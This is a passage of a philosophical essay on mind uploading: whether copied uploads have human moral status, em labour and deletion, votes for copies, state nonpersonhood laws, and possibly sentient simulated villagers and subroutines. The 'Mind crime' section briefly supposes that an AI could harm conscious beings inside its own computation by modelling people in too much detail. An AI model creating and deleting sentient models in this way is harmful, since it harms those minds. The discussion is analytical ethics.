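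Keeping a body frozen is easier than providing what an upload needs afterwards, which is a computer, legal protection and people who care what happens to it. Ruth's clinic could at least promise her these things under existing laws, and her daughter could check that it kept its promise. A client who wakes in 2130 will depend on laws nobody has written yet and on people who never knew her. In *Time Traveling Refugees*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines a similar case, in which doctors revive Ötzi, the prehistoric man whose frozen body hikers found in the Alps in 1991. Ötzi would have no useful skills, but Brooks is sure the Italian government would gladly support him for life because he could tell historians so much. That seems right for one Ötzi, but the fifty-thousandth revived client might be less welcome, since she would probably have little new to tell them.

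One reader of Song's post feared that a cruel government or a hostile artificial intelligence might use preserved brains to make people suffer for ages. Nectome lets clients ask to be cremated if the company is about to lose control of their bodies, but this helps only if the company sees the danger coming and can still act. Clients would do well to add conditions about the upload's situation, for instance that nobody may start it unless the law lets it refuse experiments, move to another host and end its own life. McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues (2025) describe preservation as a possible bridge to recovery if that ever becomes "feasible and humane". A contract could try to define "humane".

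Suppose those conditions hold and the method is safe. If the upload would be Ruth, leaving her in the freezer begins to look like withholding treatment from a patient, and the case for building the machine for her becomes much stronger than the case for building it to start a new mind. If the upload would be someone new, no patient is waiting for treatment, and her descendants would at most break a promise to a dead person by leaving her there.

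Preservation also weakens the best argument for uploading people early. A dying patient seemed to deserve an exemption from Metzinger's moratorium because she could not wait until 2050. If preservation works, she can wait, at a cost of a few hundred dollars a year. A clinic that expected 99 failed copies for each success would then have to justify uploading her now rather than keeping her frozen until its methods improved.

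## Copied persons: whether an upload has the moral status of a human being

Suppose Ruth's upload is conscious and goes back to teaching. She is an excellent maths tutor, and the clinic needs money, so it copies her. Every morning it starts a thousand Ruths from the same file. Each one teaches different children for eight hours, and in the evening the clinic deletes them all, which adds up to 365,000 deleted copies a year.

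A company that designed conscious minds for this work would face the objection that it was creating people to exploit them. The clinic can't reply that it is saving a patient's life, because one upload was enough for that. What it owes the tutors depends on whether each has the moral status Ruth had before the scan.

### Workers by the thousand

The example borrows from economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which uses standard economics to forecast a world where brain emulations, or "ems", are cheap. Employers train one em for a job and copy it as often as they like. Competition pushes nearly all wages down to within about four times the cost of renting the hardware. "Spurs", copies made at the start of a working day that retire or end by its close, do most of the work. Hanson expects ems to think of a spur's end as a part of themselves they chose not to remember, rather than as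 a death.

Caplan (2016), another economist, replied that most ems would effectively be slaves, because most people wouldn't see them as human and employers would choose docile brains to copy. Employers usually can't tell how much a worker is capable of. With ems, they could threaten a few dozen copies with death, record what they achieved, and threaten every later copy with pain for achieving less. Hanson agrees that em slavery is possible but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit, since an owner gains little by not paying a worker who earns barely more than her upkeep.

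Caplan is untroubled by his own forecast only because he thinks ems wouldn't be conscious and would feel no more than "paper in a paper-shredder". If he is wrong, he has described an atrocity. A reader of his post, Jan Mikkelsen, answered that if torture gets work out of ems, it is reasonable to think of them as conscious. That isn't proof, since a program might react to threats without feeling anything. But the doubt about whether software can feel is the same for a thousand uploads as for one, so the tutors are assumed from here on to be conscious.

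### The argument for equality

In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) compared "carbon-chauvinism" to racism. He thought it made no moral difference whether a mind ran on silicon or tissue, unless this affected how the mind functioned or what it experienced. The idea later became a pair of principles associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) words them this way: two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they differ in substrate (the first principle) or in how they came into existence (the second).

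Ruth's copies run on chips and began when somebody opened a file, so they differ from her in both ways. If the principles are right, neither difference lowers their moral status. But the principles apply only where the experience is the same, so a follower of Searle could accept both and still deny that software has any moral status. "The same functionality" must also be read loosely. A tutor can't eat or bear children, but some hospital patients can't either, and nobody thinks that lowers their moral status.

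Schwitzgebel and Garza reach a similar conclusion with fewer commitments. Their argument has two premises:

1. If one being deserves a degree of moral consideration that another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain this.
2. Some possible artificial beings do not differ from humans in any relevant respect.

It follows that some possible artificial beings deserve about as much consideration as humans do. Anyone who wants to give such a being less consideration has to name a difference that justifies it. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only psychological and social differences count directly, and that a being's body or architecture matters only through its effects on these. They accept that a religious believer might say God gave humans a higher status, but they think a god who ranked humans above psychologically identical beings would be morally deficient.

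Critics of the argument usually attack the second premise, but that premise is easier to defend for an upload than for most artificial beings. Ruth's copies love her daughter and dread the dentist because Ruth did, and the clinic set out to reproduce her brain.

In *Reality+*, David Chalmers bases his argument for the moral status of simulated people on consciousness. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five "zombies", beings that resemble humans but have no experiences. Most people he has polled would sacrifice the zombies, which suggests that consciousness matters to moral status. He then replaces the zombies with five simulated people. Since he thinks a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious too, he concludes that it would be wrong to kill the five to save one ordinary human.

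Chalmers asks us to suppose that we are in a simulation, and that our simulators could save one of their own by killing five of us. Few of us would think they were entitled to. This is his answer to the many people who will find it absurd to let a human die for the sake of some computer processes. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that brief simulations count for less. That suggestion bears on the tutors, who exist for eight hours. A hospital patient with eight hours to live has less to lose than her nurse, but the same moral status.

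The clinic might try to avoid the problem by editing the tutors so that they felt no pleasure, pain or boredom. Peter Singer holds that only beings that can suffer or enjoy things have interests, so on his view the edited tutors would no longer matter for their own sake. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines "Vulcans" who have thoughts, perceptions and goals but no good or bad feelings, and says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. His example is convincing for beings that want to go on living. If he is right, killing the edited tutors would be no less wrong, even though the editing would make them easier to exploit.

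### Life, species and family ties

Opponents of equal status for uploads could argue that only living things have moral status. If they mean that only living things can be conscious, this is the familiar doubt about whether software can be conscious. If they mean that being alive matters in itself, then a lawn's interests would come before those of a conscious upload in agony, which hardly anyone would accept.

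Membership of the human species is a more popular candidate. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains and neither they nor their friends know it. They argue that if somebody found out, it would be a cruel mistake to start treating those people as lesser beings. The species view is also hard to apply to uploads. Ruth was certainly human, so if the first upload is Ruth, she is a human being who has lost her body. Someone who accepts this but thinks the tutors are only software has to explain what the tutors lack, since they came from the same brain by the same method.

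Other views tie status to relationships. According to Bostrom and Shulman, the philosopher Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status above what its capacities alone would justify, as with pets and babies. Her view doesn't threaten the tutors' status, because she thinks certain psychological capacities are enough by themselves. A stricter version, in which status depends entirely on relationships, would leave the tutors with very little. The first upload has visitors, but a tutor knows only the children she met that morning, and the daughter she remembers will never hear of her. Under that version, the clinic could lower its workers' status just by isolating them, which is a good reason to reject it.

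Relationships do affect what particular people owe. Bostrom and Shulman point out that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's, although all the children have the same status. Ruth's daughter may well owe the first upload a weekly visit, but she can't owe weekly visits to a thousand uploads.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced her could so easily have produced someone with typical ones. Whether or not this is a good account of disability, it supports a higher status for damaged uploads, since a tutor damaged in copying could easily have been an undamaged Ruth.

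### A mind that can be restored

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives another reason for treating uploads differently. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he explores the possibility that nobody could ever copy a brain exactly. Physicists have proved that no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, and he conjectures that human choices may depend on such states. By contrast, anyone with access to an upload's file can read, trace and duplicate it.

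Aaronson opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, "except possibly by their owner". He holds that destroying something is worse the more valuable it is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace, which explains what is wrong with both murder and burning the Library of Alexandria. So deleting the last copy of an em should count as murder, while deleting one of several is "at worst like property damage". He likes this rule because we can apply it without first finding out whether ems are conscious.

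That is also the rule's main weakness. If the clinic tortured a tutor for an hour and then restored her from the file saved that morning, it would have destroyed almost nothing. To forbid this, the rule would need a clause about suffering, and then somebody would have to ask whether the tutor could suffer. The rule also treats the harm of murder as a loss to the rest of society, but a hermit whose knowledge would die with him anyway surely has a complaint of his own against his killer.

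Copies also become harder to replace the longer they live. After five years, a copy working as a tutor has friends, opinions and skills that exist nowhere else, and by Aaronson's standard, destroying that copy would be seriously wrong. So his argument doesn't give uploads as a class a lower moral status than human beings.

Schwitzgebel and Garza partly agree. They think that if one being splits into five and somebody kills one of the five ten minutes later, this is less of a tragedy than the death of someone unique. But they add that an artificial being's death could also be worse than a human's, since an eighty-year-old woman might have ten years left and her artificial twin a thousand. They also mention the philosopher Christopher Grau's suggestion that artificial beings might have a weaker sense of where one self ends and another begins, so that sacrificing one for another would wrong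 them less. A designer could perhaps build minds like that, but Ruth's copies would have an ordinary human sense of self, and each would know which one the clinic was about to delete.

### Five o'clock

An uploaded tutor who is deleted at the end of the day loses her future and that day's memories, while someone very like her starts work the next morning. Theories of branching differ on whether this is a death. But if she asks to go on living, the existence of someone similar is not a good enough reason for the clinic to delete her.

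The clinic will say that Ruth's copy agreed to be deleted. The copy remembers agreeing, because she was made from Ruth after Ruth consented that morning. But it is easier to agree that some copy will be deleted than to be that copy. If consent to research lapses when a participant withdraws, consent to deletion should too. Bostrom and Shulman also doubt that consent is enough protection for minds that can be copied, because a single unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. If one volunteer in ten thousand would happily agree to daily deletion, employers would only need to find and copy that person.

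Retirement is a possible compromise. Hanson says the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a retired tutor could live at a thousandth of normal speed for a thousandth of the cost. This is very cheap for one tutor but not for a clinic that makes a thousand a day. After a year, the clinic's 365,000 retirees would need slightly more computing than its working tutors, and the first retirees would have experienced less than nine hours of retirement. A more sensible policy would be to bring the same thousand tutors back each day instead of making new copies. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, which is roughly what the clinic would give up by treating its tutors as employees.

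Pausing a healthy copy is less serious, because she feels nothing and wakes up with the same mind. But a tutor paused for ten years misses ten years of her friends' lives, much as a prisoner would. The clinic should therefore get her permission first, except in an emergency, and set a review date as it would for a research participant.

Laws that protect human workers would protect an upload less the faster it ran. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that subjective time is the right measure of what someone gains from a longer life. An uploaded tutor running at a thousand times normal speed would finish an eight-hour day in 29 seconds, so a legal limit of eight hours' work a day would have to be measured in her subjective time. Another reader of Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey, doubted that slavery would be profitable at such speeds, since an owner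 who checked on his workers once a day would leave them unsupervised for subjective years. Daily visits from a labour inspector would leave the same gap. If an employer began hurting the tutor just after the inspector left, she would wait about 2.7 subjective years for his next visit.

### Whether identical lives add up

The tutors lead different lives, but software could also run the same life many times. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent imagines several terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains are still intact. Scientists can save them only as emulations in sealed virtual worlds, and must choose between running Alice *N* times and running *N* different people once each. Every run of Alice gets the same inputs, so every Alice has the same experiences throughout, and none knows about the others.

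If each life has value *V*, running *N* identical Alices is worth *NV*, the same as running *N* different people, and it takes fewer resources because it needs only one scan. Kent finds this hard to accept. One alternative, which he calls replication futility, is that *N* identical Alices are worth no more than one. Another, replication inferiority, is that they are worth less than *N* different people. For instance, if each new Alice counted for 90 per cent as much as the one before, a thousand would be worth about ten lives.

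Kent offers some support for futility. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, then running the same process twice may not produce a second experience. It is also hard to say how many times a computer is running a program, because one could imagine splitting every wire lengthwise and counting the halves as two computers. Bostrom and Shulman hold instead that two independent runs contain twice as much experience as one. Kent admits that the argument for inferiority is weaker. An eleventh orange is less welcome than the first because people tire of oranges, but nobody in his example could tire of copies of Alice.

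In Kent's example, Bob and the others are dying too, so scientists who ran Alice a thousand times would be letting 999 people die to give one person the same life over and over. Kent mentions this unfairness, and it could explain the intuition even if copies don't count for less. Someone could think the scientists' choice outrageous and still believe that every Alice, once she was running, counted fully.

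Futility is even less plausible when applied to bad lives. If futility were true, a sadist who had tortured one Alice could run the same torture another 999 times and do no further harm. This is very hard to believe unless the thousand runs contain only one experience. It seems better to prefer variety when deciding whom to emulate, but to ignore it when deciding how to treat people who are already being emulated.

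A discount for exact copies would also spread to near copies. Kent argues that if identical lives count for less, then lives that differ only in that one person now and then sees a slightly different shade of red must count for less too. He asks whether anyone could define a distance between two lives and a rule for how their joint value depends on it. Such a rule might also rank living people, some of whom lead rather similar lives, and he warns that people could use it to dehumanise groups they dislike. He suggests treating the distance between any two living humans as infinite. The tutors share 61 years of memories and differ by a day, so a distance rule might treat all thousand of them as barely more than one person, which would be a bad result because each woman can be in pain while the others are not.

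### One copy, one vote

Giving copies equal status causes problems for elections. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a being that splits into a million on 1 November, casts a million votes on the 2nd and merges again on the 3rd. Ruth's copies couldn't merge their memories so easily, but the clinic could start a thousand more of them in the week before a vote. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, societies must either regulate the copying or give up one person, one vote. Hanson thinks one vote per emulated mind would work badly. He considers it feasible to weight votes by how fast each mind runs, though this would require intrusive monitoring.

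The choice of rule makes a large difference, as the table shows for a hypothetical town with 10,000 biological voters and 1,000 copies of Ruth running at ten times normal speed.

| Rule | Votes for the copies | Their share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each copy | 1,000 | 9% |
| Votes weighted by speed | 10,000 | 50% |
| One vote for each person scanned | 1 | 0.01% |

Weighting votes by speed would let anybody with enough money for hardware buy an election. A single shared vote might be fair at first but would be indefensible after twenty years, when the copies had different jobs and politics. A waiting period, like the one children have before they can vote, would work better. It would have to be measured in calendar time, since a copy running a thousand times faster than a brain would complete 18 subjective years in less than a week. Bostrom and Shulman would also allow limits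 on the political power of illegally made copies. This would penalise the copies for another person's crime, but it would remove much of the motive for that crime, and the copies would keep every other right.

### Stronger claims than ours

Even if each tutor counts as one person, the tutors together may have a stronger claim to resources than the town's biological residents. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", which has a higher moral status than a human, an idea that many philosophers reject. Uploads could become super-beneficiaries by running fast and using few resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life. In a shortage, that would be a powerful argument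 for giving the energy to the digital minds.

Non-utilitarians face this problem too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most reasonable views give weight to need when distributing aid, and copies could have very great needs. They expect commercial pressure to produce huge numbers of minds that are psychologically mature, recently created and about to be deleted, though each could live for centuries. If dying young is a serious deprivation, each of those minds has a strong claim to more time. The clinic creates a thousand such claims every day. Since it could make fewer tutors, it would be wrong to avoid these claims by declaring that tutors count for less.

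A designed mind could differ from a human one much more than an upload could. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that are in bliss nearly all the time, or that want nothing except for there to be at least fourteen stars. Changing Ruth in these ways might mean she was no longer Ruth. Shulman and Bostrom also give an evolutionary reason to think human brains can feel more intense agony than joy. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal matters nearly so much, so there was more selection pressure for intense pain than for intense pleasure. A faithful upload would inherit that imbalance, but a careful designer could leave it out of a new mind. Creating a thousand copies of a human may therefore be worse, as far as suffering is concerned, than creating a thousand well-designed minds.

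### Better evidence for human feeling

Ruth's clinic has a weaker case for saying that nobody knows whether its uploads feel anything than a company has for saying so about its thousand designed tutors. The doubt has two parts: whether the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of, and whether a particular machine has that organisation. Suppose the chance of the first is 60 per cent. If a faithful upload has a 90 per cent chance of having the right organisation, because it copies a brain that certainly had it, the chance that it is conscious is 54 per cent. For a designed mind with a 20 per cent chance of having the right organisation, the chance is 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but on most views the upload is more likely to be conscious. Someone who is sure that only living tissue can feel will put both chances at zero.

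Bostrom and Shulman similarly state without qualification that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious, but say only that some AIs with very different architectures could be. Dan Hill, a reader of Caplan's post, asked which part of a human mind one would leave out of an emulation to avoid consciousness. Caplan needs to answer this question because the ems in his scenario do everything that human workers do.

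An upload's complaints are also better evidence of pain than those of a program that learned to talk from human writing. That program would mention pain because people do. In a good emulation, the words "that hurts" come from a model of the circuits that made Ruth say them. The evidence would be worse if engineers had adjusted the upload until it sounded like her, since they might have reproduced her words without the circuits behind them.

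But this better evidence does not give uploads a higher moral status than designed minds. If somebody showed that a designed mind had the same experiences as Ruth's copies, then under the principle about origins, it would have the same status. Until then, the human origin of uploads is a reason to be more confident that exploiting them is wrong.

### American laws on machine personhood

Some American states already have laws about legal personhood that might apply to the tutors. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or bring a lawsuit. It isn't the same as moral status, since a corporation has legal personhood but feels nothing.

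In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny personhood to artificial intelligence, in a law that also covers environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that owned themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which adds that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states and says their main motives are religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable for harm. It lists Tennessee's bill as passed, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.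 Both articles consider such laws premature.

It is unclear whether these laws cover an upload. In Idaho, a court would have to decide whether "artificial intelligence" includes a mind that evolved naturally and now runs on artificial hardware. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise personhood in, among other things, artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and any other member "of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Taxonomic domains are the broadest groups in biology, and software doesn't belong to any of them. Ruth's lawyer could argue that she is a human being, so the list doesn't apply to her. But *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah both have laws suggesting that embryos are people, which they justify by genetics. A judge who used genes as the test would rule against an upload, which has none.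 The lawyer could reply that both states also recognise corporations as persons, although corporations have no genes.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is much clearer. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood, and it defines AI to include any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which covers an upload. If the bill passed and the clinic opened in Ohio, the law would declare Ruth's upload nonsentient, even if the upload told a judge that she was in pain.

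The people who drafted these laws were probably thinking of chatbots, and it makes sense to stop a company from blaming its software for harm the company caused. Exempting emulations of particular people would do no harm now, because there aren't any. Without that exemption, a clinic that wanted to rent out a thousand copies of Ruth would have good reason to open in a state where none of them could sue.

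## Other minds in the upload's computer

Ruth's upload needs somewhere to live, so suppose the clinic gives her a virtual fishing village with a school, a pub and 500 villagers, all run on the same computer as her. Ruth agreed to the scan and may gain decades of life from it. But if the villagers can feel anything, the clinic has created sentient beings to keep her company, and none of them agreed to it.

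Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, complain that people who discuss uploading usually consider only the uploaded human mind. A computer that runs such a mind also has to run many other processes, some of which might be sentient. Their suffering could outweigh the upload's happiness, which would defeat the purpose of uploading.

### The villagers

The paper builds on an earlier proposal by its co-author Yampolskiy. In *Personal Universes* (2019), he doubts that anyone could combine everybody's values into a single set of goals for a superintelligent AI without sacrificing some people's interests. He proposes that the AI instead give each person a simulated universe and keep adjusting it to suit her. She could live there as an upload, or remain biological while robots look after her body. Her universe wouldn't have to be fair or free of pain,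 and she could be a king, a slave or a villain in it. Such a universe is harmless only if its other inhabitants feel nothing, and Yampolskiy does describe them as philosophical zombies or "non-playing characters".

Gamers use a similar term, non-player character, for any character the player doesn't control. Some sell swords or give directions, and others only fill out a crowd. Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in unlikely places, argues in *Do Video Game Characters Matter Morally?*, on the website Reducing Suffering, that these characters differ from animals only in degree. Many pursue goals, and some act to protect their hit points, the amount of damage they can still take. He suggests that if human sentience is a boulder, theirs might be a grain of sand.

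Ruth's villagers would need to be far more sophisticated. She taught for decades and would soon notice if a pupil could say only five sentences. A villager who could be her friend for twenty years would need memories, plans and something that worked like affection. That wouldn't prove the villager had feelings, but it would make it reckless to assume it had none. Bostrom's *The Interests of Digital Minds* (2018) compares this recklessness to that of two pest exterminators who have sealed a building. One thinks he hears knocking inside but isn't certain, so the other tells him to start fumigating.

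Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept that the clinic could in theory leave the villagers out, but they find it hard to imagine many people staying happy without company. Their reasoning is too quick, because the company could come from people who already exist. Ruth's daughter could visit, and other uploads could move in. Yampolskiy himself lets people share a universe, with a "divorce" option, though a shared universe would suit each of them less well. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that well-off digital actors could play characters who suffer. But the first upload would have no other uploads to live with, and 500 simulated villagers would probably be cheaper for a clinic than 500 actors.

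### Three ways a villager could suffer

Ziesche and Yampolskiy sort the possible causes of a character's suffering by the upload's role in them. The upload might hurt a villager on purpose, perhaps because he enjoys it. He might also hurt her unknowingly, if her mind is so alien that something harmless to a human, such as his changing the weather, is agony to her.

A villager could also suffer without the upload doing anything. Villagers might hurt one another, or be bored because they experience time at a different rate from the upload. If a shopkeeper ran a thousand times faster than Ruth, he would wait about eleven months for his next customer while she slept for eight hours.

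This kind of suffering could easily be the largest, since it doesn't depend on anyone being cruel or careless. If Ruth meets ten villagers on a typical day, the other 490 spend the whole day out of her sight.

### Processes too simple to complain

The computer would also run processes much simpler than a villager. A subroutine is a part of a program that does one task, such as sorting a list. Tomasik coined the term "suffering subroutines" in 2011, and Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?* defines them as components of a larger system that someone might see as suffering to some degree. He mainly means components too simple to speak up for themselves.

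Tomasik imagines a paradise of blissful simulated people. Their minds might still contain signals that compete to control their behavior and lose, and the operating system underneath might contain many more frustrated processes. An operating system sometimes shuts down a process before it has finished, which thwarts its goal in a very thin sense. Twenty processes might also write to the same part of a disk, each erasing what the previous one wrote, so that only one achieves its goal in that sense. Tomasik thinks you can't eliminate this kind of suffering "unless you dispense with computation altogether".

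The idea depends on two assumptions about how simple a sentient process can be. One is that sentience comes in degrees with no minimum, so that no sharp line separates a person from a sorting routine, since both take in information, process it and produce a result. The other is that pursuing a goal is a faint form of wanting something. Many people will reject both assumptions. A sorting routine doesn't meet Metzinger's conditions for suffering, for instance, because it has no conscious representation of itself.

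Even someone who accepts both assumptions will struggle to say whether a given subroutine is having a good time. Tomasik's example is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network. It nearly always succeeds, so perhaps it is happy. But it spends most of its running time without having found the route, so perhaps it is unhappy. He proposes to consider every interpretation of a process *P*, multiply the value of each by how plausibly it fits, and add up the results:

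value(*P*) = Σ value(*Cᵢ*) × plausibility(*P*, *Cᵢ*)

Suppose the interpretation "its goals are seriously frustrated" has a value of −100 and fits a simple process with a plausibility of one in a billion. One such process hardly matters, but a computer that runs a billion of them every second adds −100 every second. If "its goals are satisfied" fits equally well and has a value of +100, the total is zero. The total therefore depends almost entirely on plausibilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Tomasik says that he isn't sure how much he cares about low-level subroutines, and that he feels little concern for present-day software.

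### Laptops, stock exchanges and parts of brains

If processes this simple can suffer, then ordinary computers raise the same worry as Ruth's. Tomasik accepts this, and says that anyone who cares about game characters because they pursue goals may also have to care a little about corporations and about the software that decides how to search a database. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its parts. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), he applies the theory to stock exchanges, which broadcast prices to many computers that then change what they do. When the other speaker asks whether he thinks stock exchanges are conscious, he replies that he doesn't know but that people should take the possibility seriously.

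Some readers will take this as proof that the assumptions are wrong. Even if the assumptions are right, they give no special reason against uploading. A film studio that used the same hardware for animation would face the same objection, and fully meeting it would require switching off all the world's computers.

The worry might apply to human brains too. Tomasik describes someone who glimpses a garden hose that looks like a snake. One group of neurons pushes for fear, another for calm, and the calm group wins. Perhaps the losing group is frustrated, although the person feels only relief.

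Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine an argument that brains contain conscious parts whose experiences the person can't report. Its premises are that some parts of the brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and that being inside a larger conscious system doesn't stop them from being conscious. To show how much this could matter, they suppose that every 220 million neurons, about as many as a chicken has, could support one subject, so a human brain would hold about 400. Someone who gave each premise a one in five chance, and so gave both together a 4% chance, should expect about 17 subjects per human brain (0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1).

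Fischer and colleagues themselves think the hypothesis very unlikely. They point out that scientific theories of consciousness mostly describe which brain activity accompanies people's reports of experience, and that it is a mistake to apply such a theory to something that can't report anything. They also think functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a larger system, gives the hypothesis little support. A piece of human brain the size of a fly's brain almost certainly lacks the fly brain's organisation, because it evolved to do a small part of a much bigger job rather than to keep a fly alive.

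This is convincing for small pieces, but less so for half a brain. In a reply to their argument, Luke Roelofs calls the cerebral hemispheres an especially promising case, because surgeons have removed one hemisphere from some patients and the other can evidently function without it. Blackmon (2016) argues in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* that if minds depend only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, a typical human brain hosts many minds at once.

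If Ruth's brain does contain other subjects, they were there before the scan, and a faithful emulation would take them along with her. Uploading might prolong their lives by decades without anyone having asked them, but it wouldn't create them, whereas the villagers and the operating system would be new.

### Mind crime

Bostrom used the term "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for harm that an AI does inside its own thinking. Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI that contains trillions of suffering conscious beings. Such harm could happen without malice. An AI might model people to predict what they will do, and the most accurate models might be detailed enough to be people themselves.

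A faithful upload running at normal speed probably couldn't commit a mind crime just by thinking, since Ruth's imagination would be no more powerful than before. When a novelist imagines a murder, presumably nobody dies. The danger comes from the software around her. Suppose Ruth misses her late mother and asks for a conversation with her. The program has to predict what her mother would say, and to do this well, it may need a model that is itself a person. If Ruth finds the first version too critical and asks for a kinder one, the program may delete one woman and create another. It might even create a hundred candidates and show her only the best.

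The University of Essex's *We might one day create virtual worlds with characters* (2022) describes the makers of future virtual worlds as literal gods, who control the physics of those worlds and can do anything they like to the beings in them. In the village, a retired schoolteacher would have that power, and some of the duties that Schwitzgebel and Garza assign to such makers would now pass from the clinic to her.

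Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should create suffering minds for entertainment, and that societies need to be able to monitor privately owned computers that could house digital minds. Yampolskiy hopes that what happens in a personal universe will stay private. Both positions have some merit, because inspecting the computer for other minds could also expose Ruth's own thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would report any crime and then discard its memories of the visit. If the villagers were separate programs, the inspector could also examine them without examining Ruth's mind.

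### A sense for other people's pain

Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose that anyone who builds a computer to house human minds must give each upload a new sense, which would let her perceive measurements of the suffering of any character she was dealing with. If a measurement reached a set threshold, she "ought to stop any activities that cause the suffering". If she carried on, the system could stop her automatically or someone could punish her. They would also forbid uploads to delete characters against the characters' will, except in rare cases of self-defence.

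Ziesche and Yampolskiy prefer to detect pain by measurement rather than behaviour, because a character that feels nothing could fake a scream. Doctors already have some objective signs of pain, such as a reflex that pulls the leg away from a painful stimulus. Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect measurement to be easier in a computer, where every process can leave an exact record. They also think a ban on cruelty wouldn't be enough, because even a kind upload might not recognise an alien character's pain.

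They call their own proposal partial, and they list most of its gaps.

| What happens in the village | Whether the policy deals with it |
|---|---|
| The upload hurts a villager on purpose | Yes |
| The upload hurts a villager without realising | Yes, once the pain has begun |
| A hostile villager attacks, and the upload hits back | Undecided: exclude such villagers or allow self-defence |
| Villagers hurt one another | No |
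| The upload watches them fight, or orders them to | No, because the new sense isn't triggered |
| A villager is bored, or suffers in some alien way | No |
| Simple subroutines suffer | No |

Even where the policy applies, it relies on a measurement that nobody knows how to make. An exact record of every process doesn't show which of the recorded numbers correspond to pain. Researchers could check the leg reflex against what patients told them, but an alien villager's reports would be hard to interpret and, as Ziesche and Yampolskiy say, might be fake. The measurements would be most reliable for villagers with human-like brains, because researchers could compare those villagers with people in pain. But those villagers are also the most likely to be people, so the clinic has the least excuse for making them as company.

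The new sense would help Ruth more than it would restrain a sadist, because she would stop as soon as she knew the villagers were suffering. Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit that sadists are a troubling exception, and a sadist might take the signal as confirmation that the torture was working. Stopping such people would depend almost entirely on the automatic stop. It would also be quicker than waiting for the upload to react, which matters if the villagers' minds run faster than the upload's.

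Ziesche and Yampolskiy consider extending the sense to suffering the upload hasn't caused, so that the upload could help. They worry that this would spoil the complete freedom the world was meant to offer. The harm might go well beyond that, because if each of the 500 villagers suffered for five minutes a day, Ruth would on average be aware of nearly two people in distress at any time of day or night. It would be fairer to put the main duty on the clinic than on Ruth, who has to live there, since the clinic could design villagers who don't suffer or leave villagers out.

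### What Ruth cannot agree to

Ruth cannot consent for the villagers, just as she could not consent for her neighbours. The benefit to her does not settle the matter either, even if one simply adds up good and bad hours. If each of the 500 villagers has one bad hour a day, that makes 500 bad hours, against perhaps 16 good ones for Ruth. The villagers' own good hours might make the total positive, but then the case for the village would depend on how well they lived, and very little on whether it saved her.

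If it would be wrong to create 500 miserable villagers as company for a newly designed mind, it would therefore be just as wrong to create them for Ruth. The case for exempting her from Metzinger's moratorium also assumed at most one subject after the scan, but with the village there might be 501. Uploading makes the problem slightly harder to avoid, because an engineer could perhaps design a mind content to be alone, whereas a faithful emulation of Ruth would want people to talk to.

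But this objection is to the village, and Ruth could be uploaded without one. A living person with a good enough headset could do the same harm there without having a brain scan. If the clinic instead gave Ruth a garden, a library and regular visits from her daughter, it would answer the objection about the villagers as fully for her as it could for any designed mind.
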